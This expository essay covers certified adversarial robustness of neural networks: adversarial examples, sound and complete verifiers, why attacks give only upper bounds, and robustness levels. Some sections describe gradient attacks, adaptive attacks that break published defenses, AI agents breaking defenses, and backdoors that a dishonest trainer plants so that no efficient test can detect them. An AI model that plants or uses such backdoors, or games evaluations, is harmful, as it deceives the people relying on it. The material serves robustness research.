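# Certifying the adversarial robustness of neural networks: why the guarantee must be worst-case, and what it costs to compute

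## Adversarial inputs and what a certificate asserts

A neural network is adversarially robust if no small, permitted change to its input can make its output wrong or unsafe. Certifying robustness means proving this for every permitted change, which is different from searching for a harmful change and failing to find one. Certification draws as much on formal verification, the older practice of proving that programs and circuits meet a written specification, as on machine learning.

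Robustness suits certification better than most properties one might want from a network, because it is easy to state mathematically that small changes to a picture should not change its label. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, points out that defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is enormously hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need a network.

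### Networks and classifiers

A feedforward neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b (the biases), and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. The most common choice in the certification literature is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU layer therefore turns x into max(0, Wx + b), entry by entry, though the last layer usually omits the maximum. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, and certification concerns the resulting function from input lists to output lists.

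*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses an example small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), the other computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum. The input (0.5, 0.5) gives 1 + 0 = 1. The output equals 2x₁ wherever x₁ is at least x₂, and x₁ + x₂ elsewhere, so the function has two flat pieces that meet along a crease. Every ReLU network is made of flat pieces in this way, though most have far more creases.

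A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. For MNIST images of handwritten digits, the input is a list of 784 pixel values and the output is a list of ten scores.

### How adversarial examples came to light

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a very small change to a correctly classified image can make a neural network misclassify it. This contradicted the natural assumption that a good classifier would be steady on images very close to one it got right. Given an image x and a wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, for which the network gives x + r the wrong label while all pixel values stay in their legal range. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimizer. They found such a change for every sample they tried,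 in every network they studied. For AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, they produced a set of altered photographs that a person can hardly tell from the originals, all of which the network labelled "ostrich". They named such inputs adversarial examples.

Random noise did much less harm than a directed change. Classifiers still labeled about half the digits correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The effect was also not specific to one training run, since among six digit classifiers, adversarial examples made for one model caused errors in another at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

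*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier explanations blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A weighted sum is enough to show the effect. If the sum has n inputs, its weights have average size m, and an adversary can move each input by at most ε, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n. This increase grows with the number of inputs even when ε stays fixed. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so with weights of size 0.1 and moves of 0.03, the aligned changes add up to about 9.2. If the signs of the moves are random, the changes mostly cancel and typically total about 0.17.

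The same reasoning led them to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that computes the gradient of the network's error once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. On digit images with ε = 0.25, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

### Which changes count

A guarantee must specify exactly which changes it covers. The usual choice is all inputs within distance ε of a given input x₀. This set is called a ball, and its shape depends on how distance is measured. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference in any single value, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε allows every value to change independently by up to ε at the same time. The ℓ2 distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so an ℓ2 ball limits the combined change across the whole image.

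A common radius for colour images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ distance. Digital images often store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, which programs rescale to the range from 0 to 1. One level is then 1/255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every colour value rise or fall by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Even if colour values are limited to whole levels, the ball around a 32-by-32 image can contain 17^3072 images, a number with 3,780 digits. Verifiers generally treat the values as continuous, which makes the set infinite.

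The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances allow quite different changes to an image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, and turning one black pixel white moves it √3, or about 1.73. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 therefore includes both the faint change to the whole image and the conspicuous change to one pixel, whereas the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 excludes the one-pixel change.

With the ball as the input set, the definition of robustness at x₀ is short. Writing f for the network,

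for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀)).

The statement must hold for every input in the ball, so a single input that changes the prediction makes it false, however improbable that input is. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, likewise describe adversarial inputs as designed to cause a worst-case prediction, and treat random noise as a separate problem. The definition compares the network's predictions with its own prediction at x₀, not with the true label. A network that mislabels x₀ can therefore be perfectly robust there and wrong across the whole ball, so researchers who report results over a test set usually credit a certificate only where the network labels the original input correctly.

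### One input or all of them

A certificate of this kind covers only one ball, so someone has to run the verification again for each new photograph. Athavale and colleagues note that no useful classifier can have the same property everywhere, which would require any two inputs within ε of each other to get the same label. Along a straight line from a picture labelled "dog" to a picture labelled "cat", the label must change somewhere, and two points on either side of the change can be arbitrarily close together.

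Athavale and colleagues exempt inputs on which the network has low confidence, since confidence tends to be low near decision boundaries. In the weaker of their two versions, a violation requires two nearby inputs that the network labels differently, with high confidence in both. If the threshold is 80%, a dog picture classified at 95% confidence can turn into a cat at 60% without violating the property. Proving even this version takes a lot of computation, because the proof has to follow two inputs through the network at once. Athavale and colleagues report that the previous limit was 15 ReLUs, and they raise it to networks with layers of up to 500. Tools for the one-input property, which most certification work concerns, already handle thousands of neurons.

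### Why anyone would want a proof

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the distance, direction and heading of an intruding aircraft, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early design stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe in *Reluplex* how developers explored replacing the table with 45 small ReLU networks that together need less than 3 megabytes.

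Replacing the table with a network saved memory but made the system harder to verify. Previous certification work had included running the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. A table has finitely many entries, which can in principle all be inspected, but a network accepts a continuum of inputs, so any set of simulations leaves infinitely many encounters untested. The desired guarantee is a statement such as "whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is a strong right turn." This statement covers a region of possible encounters rather than a ball around one of them, but it has the same "for every" form. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the general pattern as a set of inputs, a condition on the outputs, and a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set.

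### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output, and tries to determine whether the condition holds for every input in the set. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) models it as a function that returns 1 for a proof, −1 for a counterexample and 0 for an inconclusive run. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A report of "proved" with no further evidence can't be checked this way, so its reliability depends on the verifier.

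A verifier is sound if it never calls an unsafe network safe. Because soundness matters so much, the field's annual contest penalizes wrong answers far more than it rewards correct ones. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that gives 10 points for a correct answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe", nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound.

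A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) uses a slightly different definition, calling an algorithm complete if it declares every true property true. A program that answers "safe" to everything would meet this definition. For a sound verifier that always halts, the two definitions are equivalent, because if it proves every true property, any property it fails to prove must be false.

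Many verifiers are sound but incomplete, meaning that they never prove a false property but can fail to prove a true one. The true outputs of the two-unit network from earlier range from 0 to 2. Athavale and colleagues use a method that takes little compute to enclose these outputs in a larger, simpler set, which ranges from 0 to 3. This enclosure proves that the output always stays below 3.5. It can't prove that the output always stays below 2.5, even though this is true, so the method returns "unknown". *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that complete verifiers struggle to scale and that incomplete ones lose too much precision on deep networks.

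### Some terms from optimization and complexity theory

Explaining that difficulty requires the idea of convexity. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Discs are convex, as are ℓ∞ and ℓ2 balls, but rings are not. A function is convex if the segment joining any two points of its graph never falls below the graph, as with a bowl. When a convex function is minimized over a convex set, any local minimum, meaning a point at least as low as all those near it, is also at least as low as every other point in the set. A nonconvex function can have many local minima, and finding one doesn't show that it is the lowest. The ReLU is itself convex. Nonconvexity arises when a later layer gives it a negative weight, because −max(0, z) bends downward, and real networks mix positive and negative weights.

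A linear program is the problem of finding the smallest or largest value of a linear function whose variables must satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. For example, minimizing x₁ − 2x₂ with both variables between 0 and 1 is a linear program, and the minimum is −2, at the point (0, 1). An ℓ∞ ball is defined by linear inequalities, two per pixel, and the weighted sums in a layer are linear equations. Without the ReLUs, finding the worst input in an ℓ∞ ball would therefore be a linear program.

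Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Theorists usually consider a problem tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time. If a method needs 2^n steps for n variables, by contrast, the number of steps doubles with each added variable.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The P versus NP question, still open in late November 2026, asks whether any such algorithm exists. Most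 computer scientists expect that none does, and Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in that at 96%.

We now know that NP-hard problems don't all take exponential time. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gave a method for 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of three-part logical conditions. The method's running time grows more slowly than any exponential. This has not changed practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that a similar algorithm from OpenAI amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits in the memory of any computer. NP-hardness also describes only a problem's hardest instances, so others may be easier. Katz and colleagues expected their verifier to perform poorly in the worst case because of NP-hardness,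 but found many of its actual runs quite manageable.

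## Why surviving tests and attacks does not certify robustness

Proving that a network is robust takes much more computation than testing it. The argument for requiring a proof, even when a network has passed millions of tests and looks safe, has three premises.

1. An adversary chooses the input, so one harmful input matters even if it would practically never turn up by chance.
2. Harmful inputs can make up a vanishing share of the permitted ones.
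3. A search that finds no harmful input shows only that this search failed.

If these premises hold, only a guarantee covering every permitted input can rule out a successful attack. Whether the premise about the adversary holds depends on the setting. Nobody chooses the noise in a camera sensor, so where noise is the only concern, knowing the probability of failure may be enough. The other two premises are claims about networks and attack methods, and they need evidence.

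### Random tests of a linear classifier

A linear classifier is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how rare harmful inputs can be. Its safety level, the right class's score minus a rival's, is w·x + b, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The margin, m, is the safety level at the original image. If each input value can change by at most ε, the worst change moves every value by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the safety level by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

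If each value independently moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the typical effect (the standard deviation) is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With d weights of equal size, the worst change is √d times the typical one, or about 55 times for the 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image.

Suppose the margin is half the worst-case drop. With weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.03, as in the previous section, the worst-case drop is 9.2 and the margin is 4.6, so an adversary can lower the safety level from 4.6 to −4.6. A random test does harm only if it lowers the safety level by at least 4.6, which is nearly 28 times its typical effect. For that to happen, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 coins must land the harmful way, compared with an average of 1,536.

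A short calculation bounds the chance of this. Let S be the number of harmful moves minus the number of helpful ones, so that the test succeeds when S is at least d/2. Each coin multiplies the quantity e^(S/2) by either e^(1/2) or e^(−1/2). The average of those two factors is about 1.128, so the average of e^(S/2) is about 1.128^d, which is less than e^(d/8). Success requires e^(S/2) to reach e^(d/4). A positive quantity can reach k times its average at most 1/k of the time, so the probability of success is at most

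e^(d/8) / e^(d/4) = e^(−d/8) = e^(−384), or about 10^(−167).

A computer running a trillion such tests every second since the Big Bang would have had a chance below 10^(−137) of finding even one failure. Drawing the test inputs from the whole ball instead of only its corners does not help, because the same bound applies. The chance of finding a failure depends strongly on how many inputs the classifier takes. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the bound is e^(−98), around 10^(−43), while for a classifier with two inputs, a test at a random corner hits the worst one a quarter of the time.

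### What an attack measures

An adversary who knows the weights can compute a perturbation instead of choosing one at random. For a linear classifier, the gradient of the margin is the weight vector w, so the fast gradient sign method reaches the worst point in one step. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient describes only the piece that contains the current input. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) estimates the smallest margin within ε of an image as m − ε‖∇m‖₁, where m is the margin at the image and ∇m is its gradient. This is the linear formula with the gradient in place of the weights. The estimate is exact if the whole ε-ball around the image lies on one linear piece. Otherwise it can be too high or too low.

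Attackers therefore usually take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a point in the ball, steps in the direction that most increases the network's error, returns to the ball if it has left it, and repeats. PGD can still miss a failure. For example, if there is a single input x between 0 and 1 and the safety level is 1 − 20·max(0, x − 0.9), the gradient is zero wherever x is below 0.9. A search that starts at 0.5 never moves, even though the safety level is −1 at x = 1. Fifty random tests would expose this failure more than nine times out of ten, so random testing works better than following the gradient here, the reverse of the linear case.

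Every attack produces an input from the ball, and the safety level at that input is at least the minimum over the ball. An attack can therefore overestimate that minimum but never underestimate it.

The same reasoning applies to a whole test set. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and on which every attack tried has failed. Certified accuracy is the share labeled correctly and proved robust by a verifier. The true robust accuracy lies between the two. If 500 of 1,000 images survive the attacks and a verifier proves 450 of them robust, the true figure is between 45% and 50%, and further attacks can only lower the upper bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify.

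An empirical figure is also harder to refute than a certificate. Jung and Szyller point out that a single adversarial example inside the certified radius disproves a certificate, whereas a report of 50% robust accuracy already allows for failures. Someone who doubts the 50% has to build a better attack and run it over the test set again.

### Defenses that passed their authors' attacks

Researchers have done that many times. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one year of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. All were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. The study left out two defenses that came with proofs.

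Seven of the nine defenses relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Some included a step with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Gradient attacks had failed because the gradient was useless, even though adversarial examples existed. Athalye and colleagues used attacks that worked around this problem and, within each defense's original limits on input changes, broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Four of the seven had been tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 0.031. The new attacks reduced their accuracy to between 0% and 9%.

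Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training, did not rely on obfuscated gradients and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. An empirical figure can therefore hold up, but it is hard to know beforehand which ones will. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients. One is that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Other researchers then treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defense did not rely on obfuscated gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that the five signs do not cover every case, so they cannot serve as a conclusive test.

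In 2017 almost no one tested a new defense against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defense, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen recent defenses from the leading conferences, almost all of which had already undergone adaptive evaluations, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen for variety, so the result is not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general, but they did report on every defense they had initially selected. The attacks needed no new techniques. Often the original evaluators had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense, without adapting it to their own.

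Tramèr and colleagues also found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Five years later, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), a group that included two of the same researchers, tested how well AI agents could break defenses. Their benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, contains 51 defenses in their original research code and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as teaching exercises. An agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed limit, 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It succeeds if the defended network's accuracy falls below half its accuracy without an attack.

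In the March 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), the best agent broke 11 of the 51 research defenses, or about 21%. The July conference version reports 30% for the best single model named, Claude Opus 4, and 37% for several agents combined. The combined agents also broke 87% of the exercises. These agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026. Success in the benchmark doesn't prove that a defense is broken, since the organizers may have run some defenses with poor settings.

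In the March version, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Carlini and colleagues found that the agents kept calling functions that the old release lacks. The survival of these defenses is therefore not evidence that they are robust.

The pattern extends to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve defenses, most of them with attack success rates above 90%. The original papers had reported rates near zero for most of these defenses. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised attack algorithms that outperform more than 30 existing ones.

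Even an accurate average can hide images that are much easier to attack. To look for such images, Jung and Szyller selected the 1% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest estimated margins, relabeled each with its runner-up class, and trained a network adversarially on the resulting dataset. A standard attack with a radius of 8/255 succeeded on 36.82% of the ordinary images that the network had classified correctly. On the relabeled images whose planted label the network had learned, an attack with the same radius restored the original label 91.10% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the planted labels were wrong and the attack only had to restore the right ones. But it shows that a success rate measured on typical images can be a poor estimate for the images an adversary would pick.

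### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even as attacks improve, an adversarial example that they miss can still do harm if someone else can find it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a situation in which exactly one party can find such an example.

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company returns a classifier that works well but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. They call such a backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing.

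The strength of this property depends on what the tester can see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes two levels of access. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. A white-box tester also has every weight and the training data. Both testers are limited to polynomial time, which rules out exhaustive search.

The black-box construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only someone with the secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The dishonest trainer adds a signature check that runs alongside the ordinary classifier and treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's answer. The construction assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, exist.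 This is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

Suppose that the original classifier was perfectly robust. After the tampering, every input has an adversarial example close by, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time attack without the key can find one. This holds even if the attacker has all the weights, because finding one would amount to forging a signature. Random tests are also unlikely to find one, since inputs with valid signatures are extremely rare. The network would therefore withstand every feasible attack despite being robust nowhere. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, which the construction does not hide.

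Hiding the backdoor from a white-box tester is harder, but Goldwasser and colleagues do it for certain networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, planting a hidden pattern in them. In one version, detecting the pattern is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in high dimensions), and much of post-quantum cryptography relies on these problems being hard. A second version, for ReLU networks, relies on the difficulty of finding a faint, sparse pattern in noisy data.

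Goldwasser and colleagues call undetectable backdoors a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness, and the obstacle affects verifiers as well as attacks. A training method might yield robust networks but also allow a backdoor that is undetectable even with white-box access. A sound polynomial-time verifier can never certify a backdoored network, because every input to that network has an adversarial example. If the verifier certified the honestly trained networks with any appreciable frequency, its answers could be used to tell them from the backdoored ones, and the backdoor would be detectable. So it must return "unknown" almost every time on the honest networks, however robust they are. The argument does not rule out verifiers that take exponential time, or networks trained in a way that makes them easy to certify. If a fast sound verifier regularly certifies the networks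 a training method produces, that method cannot have such a backdoor.

It is less clear how much of this applies to real networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box result covers only single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution, and that a later extension to arbitrary networks depends on a cryptographic tool that is still impractical.

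Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also report that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the backdoor in the lattice-based construction. The honestly trained networks must then be open to the same attack, since otherwise it would reveal which network had been tampered with. That construction therefore yields two fragile networks that look alike. The signature construction instead pairs a robust network with a non-robust one, and there the tester can attack the network but must not recognize the signature check in its weights.

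Bogdanov and colleagues also build backdoors for a class of deep networks that a tester cannot detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing time. But these backdoors produce very different inputs with unusually similar outputs, while robustness certificates address the opposite failure.

### How close attacks come in practice

Most networks contain no planted backdoor and don't rely on a trick that spoils the gradient. For these networks, there is good evidence that strong standard attacks come close to measuring true robustness, at least where researchers have been able to check. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) ran both AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and a complete verifier on networks they had trained to be easy to certify. They also attacked the adversarially trained networks that had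 served as teachers.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Trained for certification: accuracy under attack | Trained for certification: certified accuracy | Adversarially trained: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.55% | 98.53% | 98.97% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 94.64% | 93.98% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 68.39% | 65.08% | 72.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36.69% | 35.84% | 41.99% |

For the networks trained for certification, the attacks overestimate robust accuracy by at most 3.31 percentage points, and by at most 0.85 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Part of these gaps may exist only because the verifier ran out of time.

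The adversarially trained networks mostly do better under attack, but Melis and colleagues put their certified accuracy, the proven lower bound, at about zero. The verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds. The 41.99% figure is probably not far off, because adversarial training has held up well against attacks designed to break it, but that judgment is based on its record rather than on a proof.

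*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives similar figures for ℓ2 balls. Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by 0 to 2 points on nine networks whose training limited how quickly the output can change with the input, and by 2 to 14.5 points on five networks trained without that limit.

The largest of these gaps partly supports the practitioner. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network keeps 63.5% accuracy under PGD. An earlier version of the verifier certified 9%, and the new one, combined with systematic case splitting, certifies 49%. Neither the network nor the attack changed, so at least 40 points of the original gap came from the weakness of the verifier. The remaining 14.5 points could come from the verifier still being too weak, from PGD missing adversarial examples, or both.

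Attacks alone would not have revealed any of this. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, they gave 36.69% for one network and 41.99% for the other. From these figures alone, a reader could not tell that the first was within a percentage point of the true value and that the second had almost no proof to support it.

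## The deterministic robustness level and its probabilistic counterpart

For any single image, attacks give upper bounds on a number that verifiers bound from below. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020) call this number the deterministic robustness level in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*. They also define a bound that is easier to compute and a version that tolerates rare failures. A network with three inputs is enough to show how much the three numbers can differ.

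### The worst safety level

Write y for the list of outputs that a network f produces. The safety level of y is a linear function of it,

s(y) = aᵀy + b,

where aᵀy is a weighted sum of the outputs with weights a, and b is a constant. Whoever specifies the property picks a and b so that s(y) is nonnegative exactly when y is safe. For a classifier, this is the lead of the right class over a rival, as before: a has a 1 for the right class, a −1 for the rival and zeros elsewhere, and b is 0.

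The output set 𝒴 contains every output that the network produces on the input set. The deterministic robustness level is the lowest safety level in it:

r* = inf { aᵀy + b : y in 𝒴 }.

The infimum, inf, is the largest number that no safety level in the set falls below. For a continuous network on a ball that includes its boundary, it is a minimum, attained by some permitted input. If r* is nonnegative, every permitted input is safe; otherwise, at least one is unsafe.

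### A network small enough to solve exactly

Take a network with three inputs and the output

g(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + |x₂ − x₃| + |x₁ − x₃|.

Since |z| = max(0, z) + max(0, −z), this is a hidden layer of six ReLUs whose outputs are added. Each input may lie within ε of 0, and the output is safe if it is at most a threshold τ. The safety level is therefore τ − g(x), with a = −1 and b = τ.

The output is always twice the range of the inputs, meaning twice the largest minus the smallest. The gap between the largest and the smallest input is one of the three terms, and the two gaps on either side of the middle input add up to the same amount. For (0.1, −0.05, 0.2), the three gaps are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5, and the range is 0.25. The range can't exceed 2ε, so the largest output is 4ε and

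r* = τ − 4ε.

With ε = 0.2, the output set is the interval from 0 to 0.8. A threshold of τ = 1 gives r* = 0.2, so the network is robust. A threshold of τ = 0.78 gives r* = −0.02, and the input (0.2, 0, −0.2) is unsafe.

### Bounds from either side

As in the previous section, the safety level at any input an attack finds is an upper bound on r*. In the example with τ = 0.78, an attack that stops at (0.15, 0, −0.2) reaches a safety level of 0.08, so r* is at most 0.08 but could still be negative.

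A gradient attack that starts at (0, 0, 0) never moves, because all six ReLUs receive zero and common software treats a ReLU's slope at zero as zero. From almost any other starting point, the gradient of the output is 2 for the largest input, −2 for the smallest and 0 for the middle one. Projected gradient descent then pushes the largest and smallest inputs to 0.2 and −0.2 and finds the true minimum.

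To bound r* from below, replace the output set with a larger set 𝒴̂ that contains it and is easier to minimize over. The surrogate bound is

r̂ = inf { aᵀy + b : y in 𝒴̂ }.

The minimum in r̂ covers every output that the minimum in r* covers, and the extra members of 𝒴̂ can only lower it. So r̂ ≤ r*, and a nonnegative r̂ proves that the network is robust. With τ = 1, the interval from 0 to 0.9 gives r̂ = 0.1, which proves robustness, but the interval from 0 to 1.2 gives r̂ = −0.2, which is inconclusive. Verifiers can build such sets in several ways without first knowing the output set.

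A smaller surrogate set gives a better bound if it lies inside the larger one, but otherwise it may give a worse one. Anderson and Sojoudi show this with a network that applies a ReLU to each of two inputs. The output set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), and an output is safe if its second coordinate is at least −0.5, so r* = 0.5. The smallest disc containing the triangle has centre (1, 0) and radius 1. It extends down to −1, so r̂ = −0.5. A larger disc with centre (1, 0.75) and radius 1.25 also contains the triangle but extends down only to −0.5, so r̂ = 0, which is just enough to prove safety. The bound depends only on how tight the surrogate set is in the direction of a.

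### Several rivals and the largest safe radius

A single linear function compares the right class with one rival. A classifier with K classes has K − 1 rivals, and its prediction is right only if the right class leads all of them. Certifying one digit image therefore requires computing nine robustness levels, and certifying one ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 possible classes, requires 999. The rivals can be treated separately because the smallest lead over all inputs and rivals is the same whether one minimizes over inputs or rivals first. The classifier is therefore robust exactly when the smallest of the K − 1 levels is nonnegative.

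The calculation so far takes the radius ε as given, but people often want the largest radius at which the network is still robust. A larger ball contains the smaller one, so r* cannot rise as ε grows, and a bisection search finds the point where it crosses zero. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies this search to surrogate bounds. The search starts with one radius that passes and one that fails, tests the midpoint, and keeps the half of the interval in which the result changes from pass to fail.

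In the example with τ = 0.78, the radius 0 passes and 0.4 fails. The search next tries 0.2, which fails with r* at −0.02, then 0.1 and 0.15, which both pass, and it converges to 0.195. After ten steps the remaining interval is about 0.0004 wide. If the search uses r̂ instead of r*, it will usually stop at a smaller radius, but that radius is still a valid certificate because the verifier has proved the property for the whole ball.

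### Letting a few inputs fail

The probabilistic robustness level needs one more ingredient, a probability distribution for the input. Let X be a random input from the input set, and let η be the tolerated probability of failure. Then

r̄(η) = sup { r : P( s(f(X)) ≥ r ) ≥ 1 − η }.

The supremum, sup, is the counterpart of the infimum, so r̄(η) is the highest safety level that a random input reaches with probability at least 1 − η. If r̄(0.01) is positive, a random input is unsafe with probability at most 1%.

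This level is never below r*. Every permitted input has a safety level of at least r*, so a random one reaches r* with probability 1, which is at least 1 − η. That makes r* one of the values over which the supremum runs. Together with the surrogate bound this gives the order

r̂ ≤ r* ≤ r̄(η).

Suppose the three inputs of the example are independent and uniform between −0.2 and 0.2. With τ = 0.78, a triple of inputs is unsafe if its range (the largest value minus the smallest) exceeds 0.39, which is 97.5% of the largest possible range. The chance that three uniform points fit within a fraction t of their interval is 3t² − 2t³. (Any of the three can be the lowest, and the other two must lie within a fraction t of the interval above it, or within the rest of the interval if that is shorter. Integrating over the position of the lowest point gives 3t²(1 − t) + t³.) For t = 0.975 this is 0.99816,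 so only 0.18% of random triples are unsafe.

A hundred random tests would all pass with probability 0.83. The probabilistic level r̄(0.01) is about +0.027, well on the safe side, while r* is −0.02. Lowering the tolerance to η = 0.001 reduces r̄ to about −0.005, and at η = 0, r̄ equals r*.

Unlike r*, the probabilistic level also depends on the noise. If each input is instead −0.2 or 0.2 with equal probability, the output is 0.8 unless all three inputs agree, which happens in two of the eight cases. The share of random inputs that are unsafe therefore rises from 0.18% to 75%, although the network, the ball and r* are unchanged.

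With several rival classes, the probabilistic levels are harder to combine than the deterministic ones. If each of nine rivals overtakes the right class with probability at most 1%, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 9%. A tester can avoid this looser bound by checking the smallest of the nine leads on every sample.

### What random tests can prove

Random tests can give a guarantee about r̄(η). If more than a share η of inputs is unsafe, N independent random tests all pass with probability below (1 − η)^N. With η = 0.01 and N = 1,375, that is less than one in a million. So after 1,375 passes and no failures, a tester can state with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that the failure probability is at most 1%. The confidence describes the procedure. If a network's failure probability is above 1%, the procedure would wrongly approve it in less than one in a million runs.

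The calculation doesn't involve the number of layers or inputs, and the tester only has to be able to run the network, not see its weights. In their companion paper on random input noise, Anderson and Sojoudi use a general theorem about optimization with random constraints to reach a similar guarantee. The theorem requires (2/η)(ln(1/δ) + 1) samples, where δ is the permitted chance of a false guarantee. For the same figures, that is 2,964 samples. The direct argument requires fewer than half as many because it uses the fact that there is only one number to estimate, the minimum.

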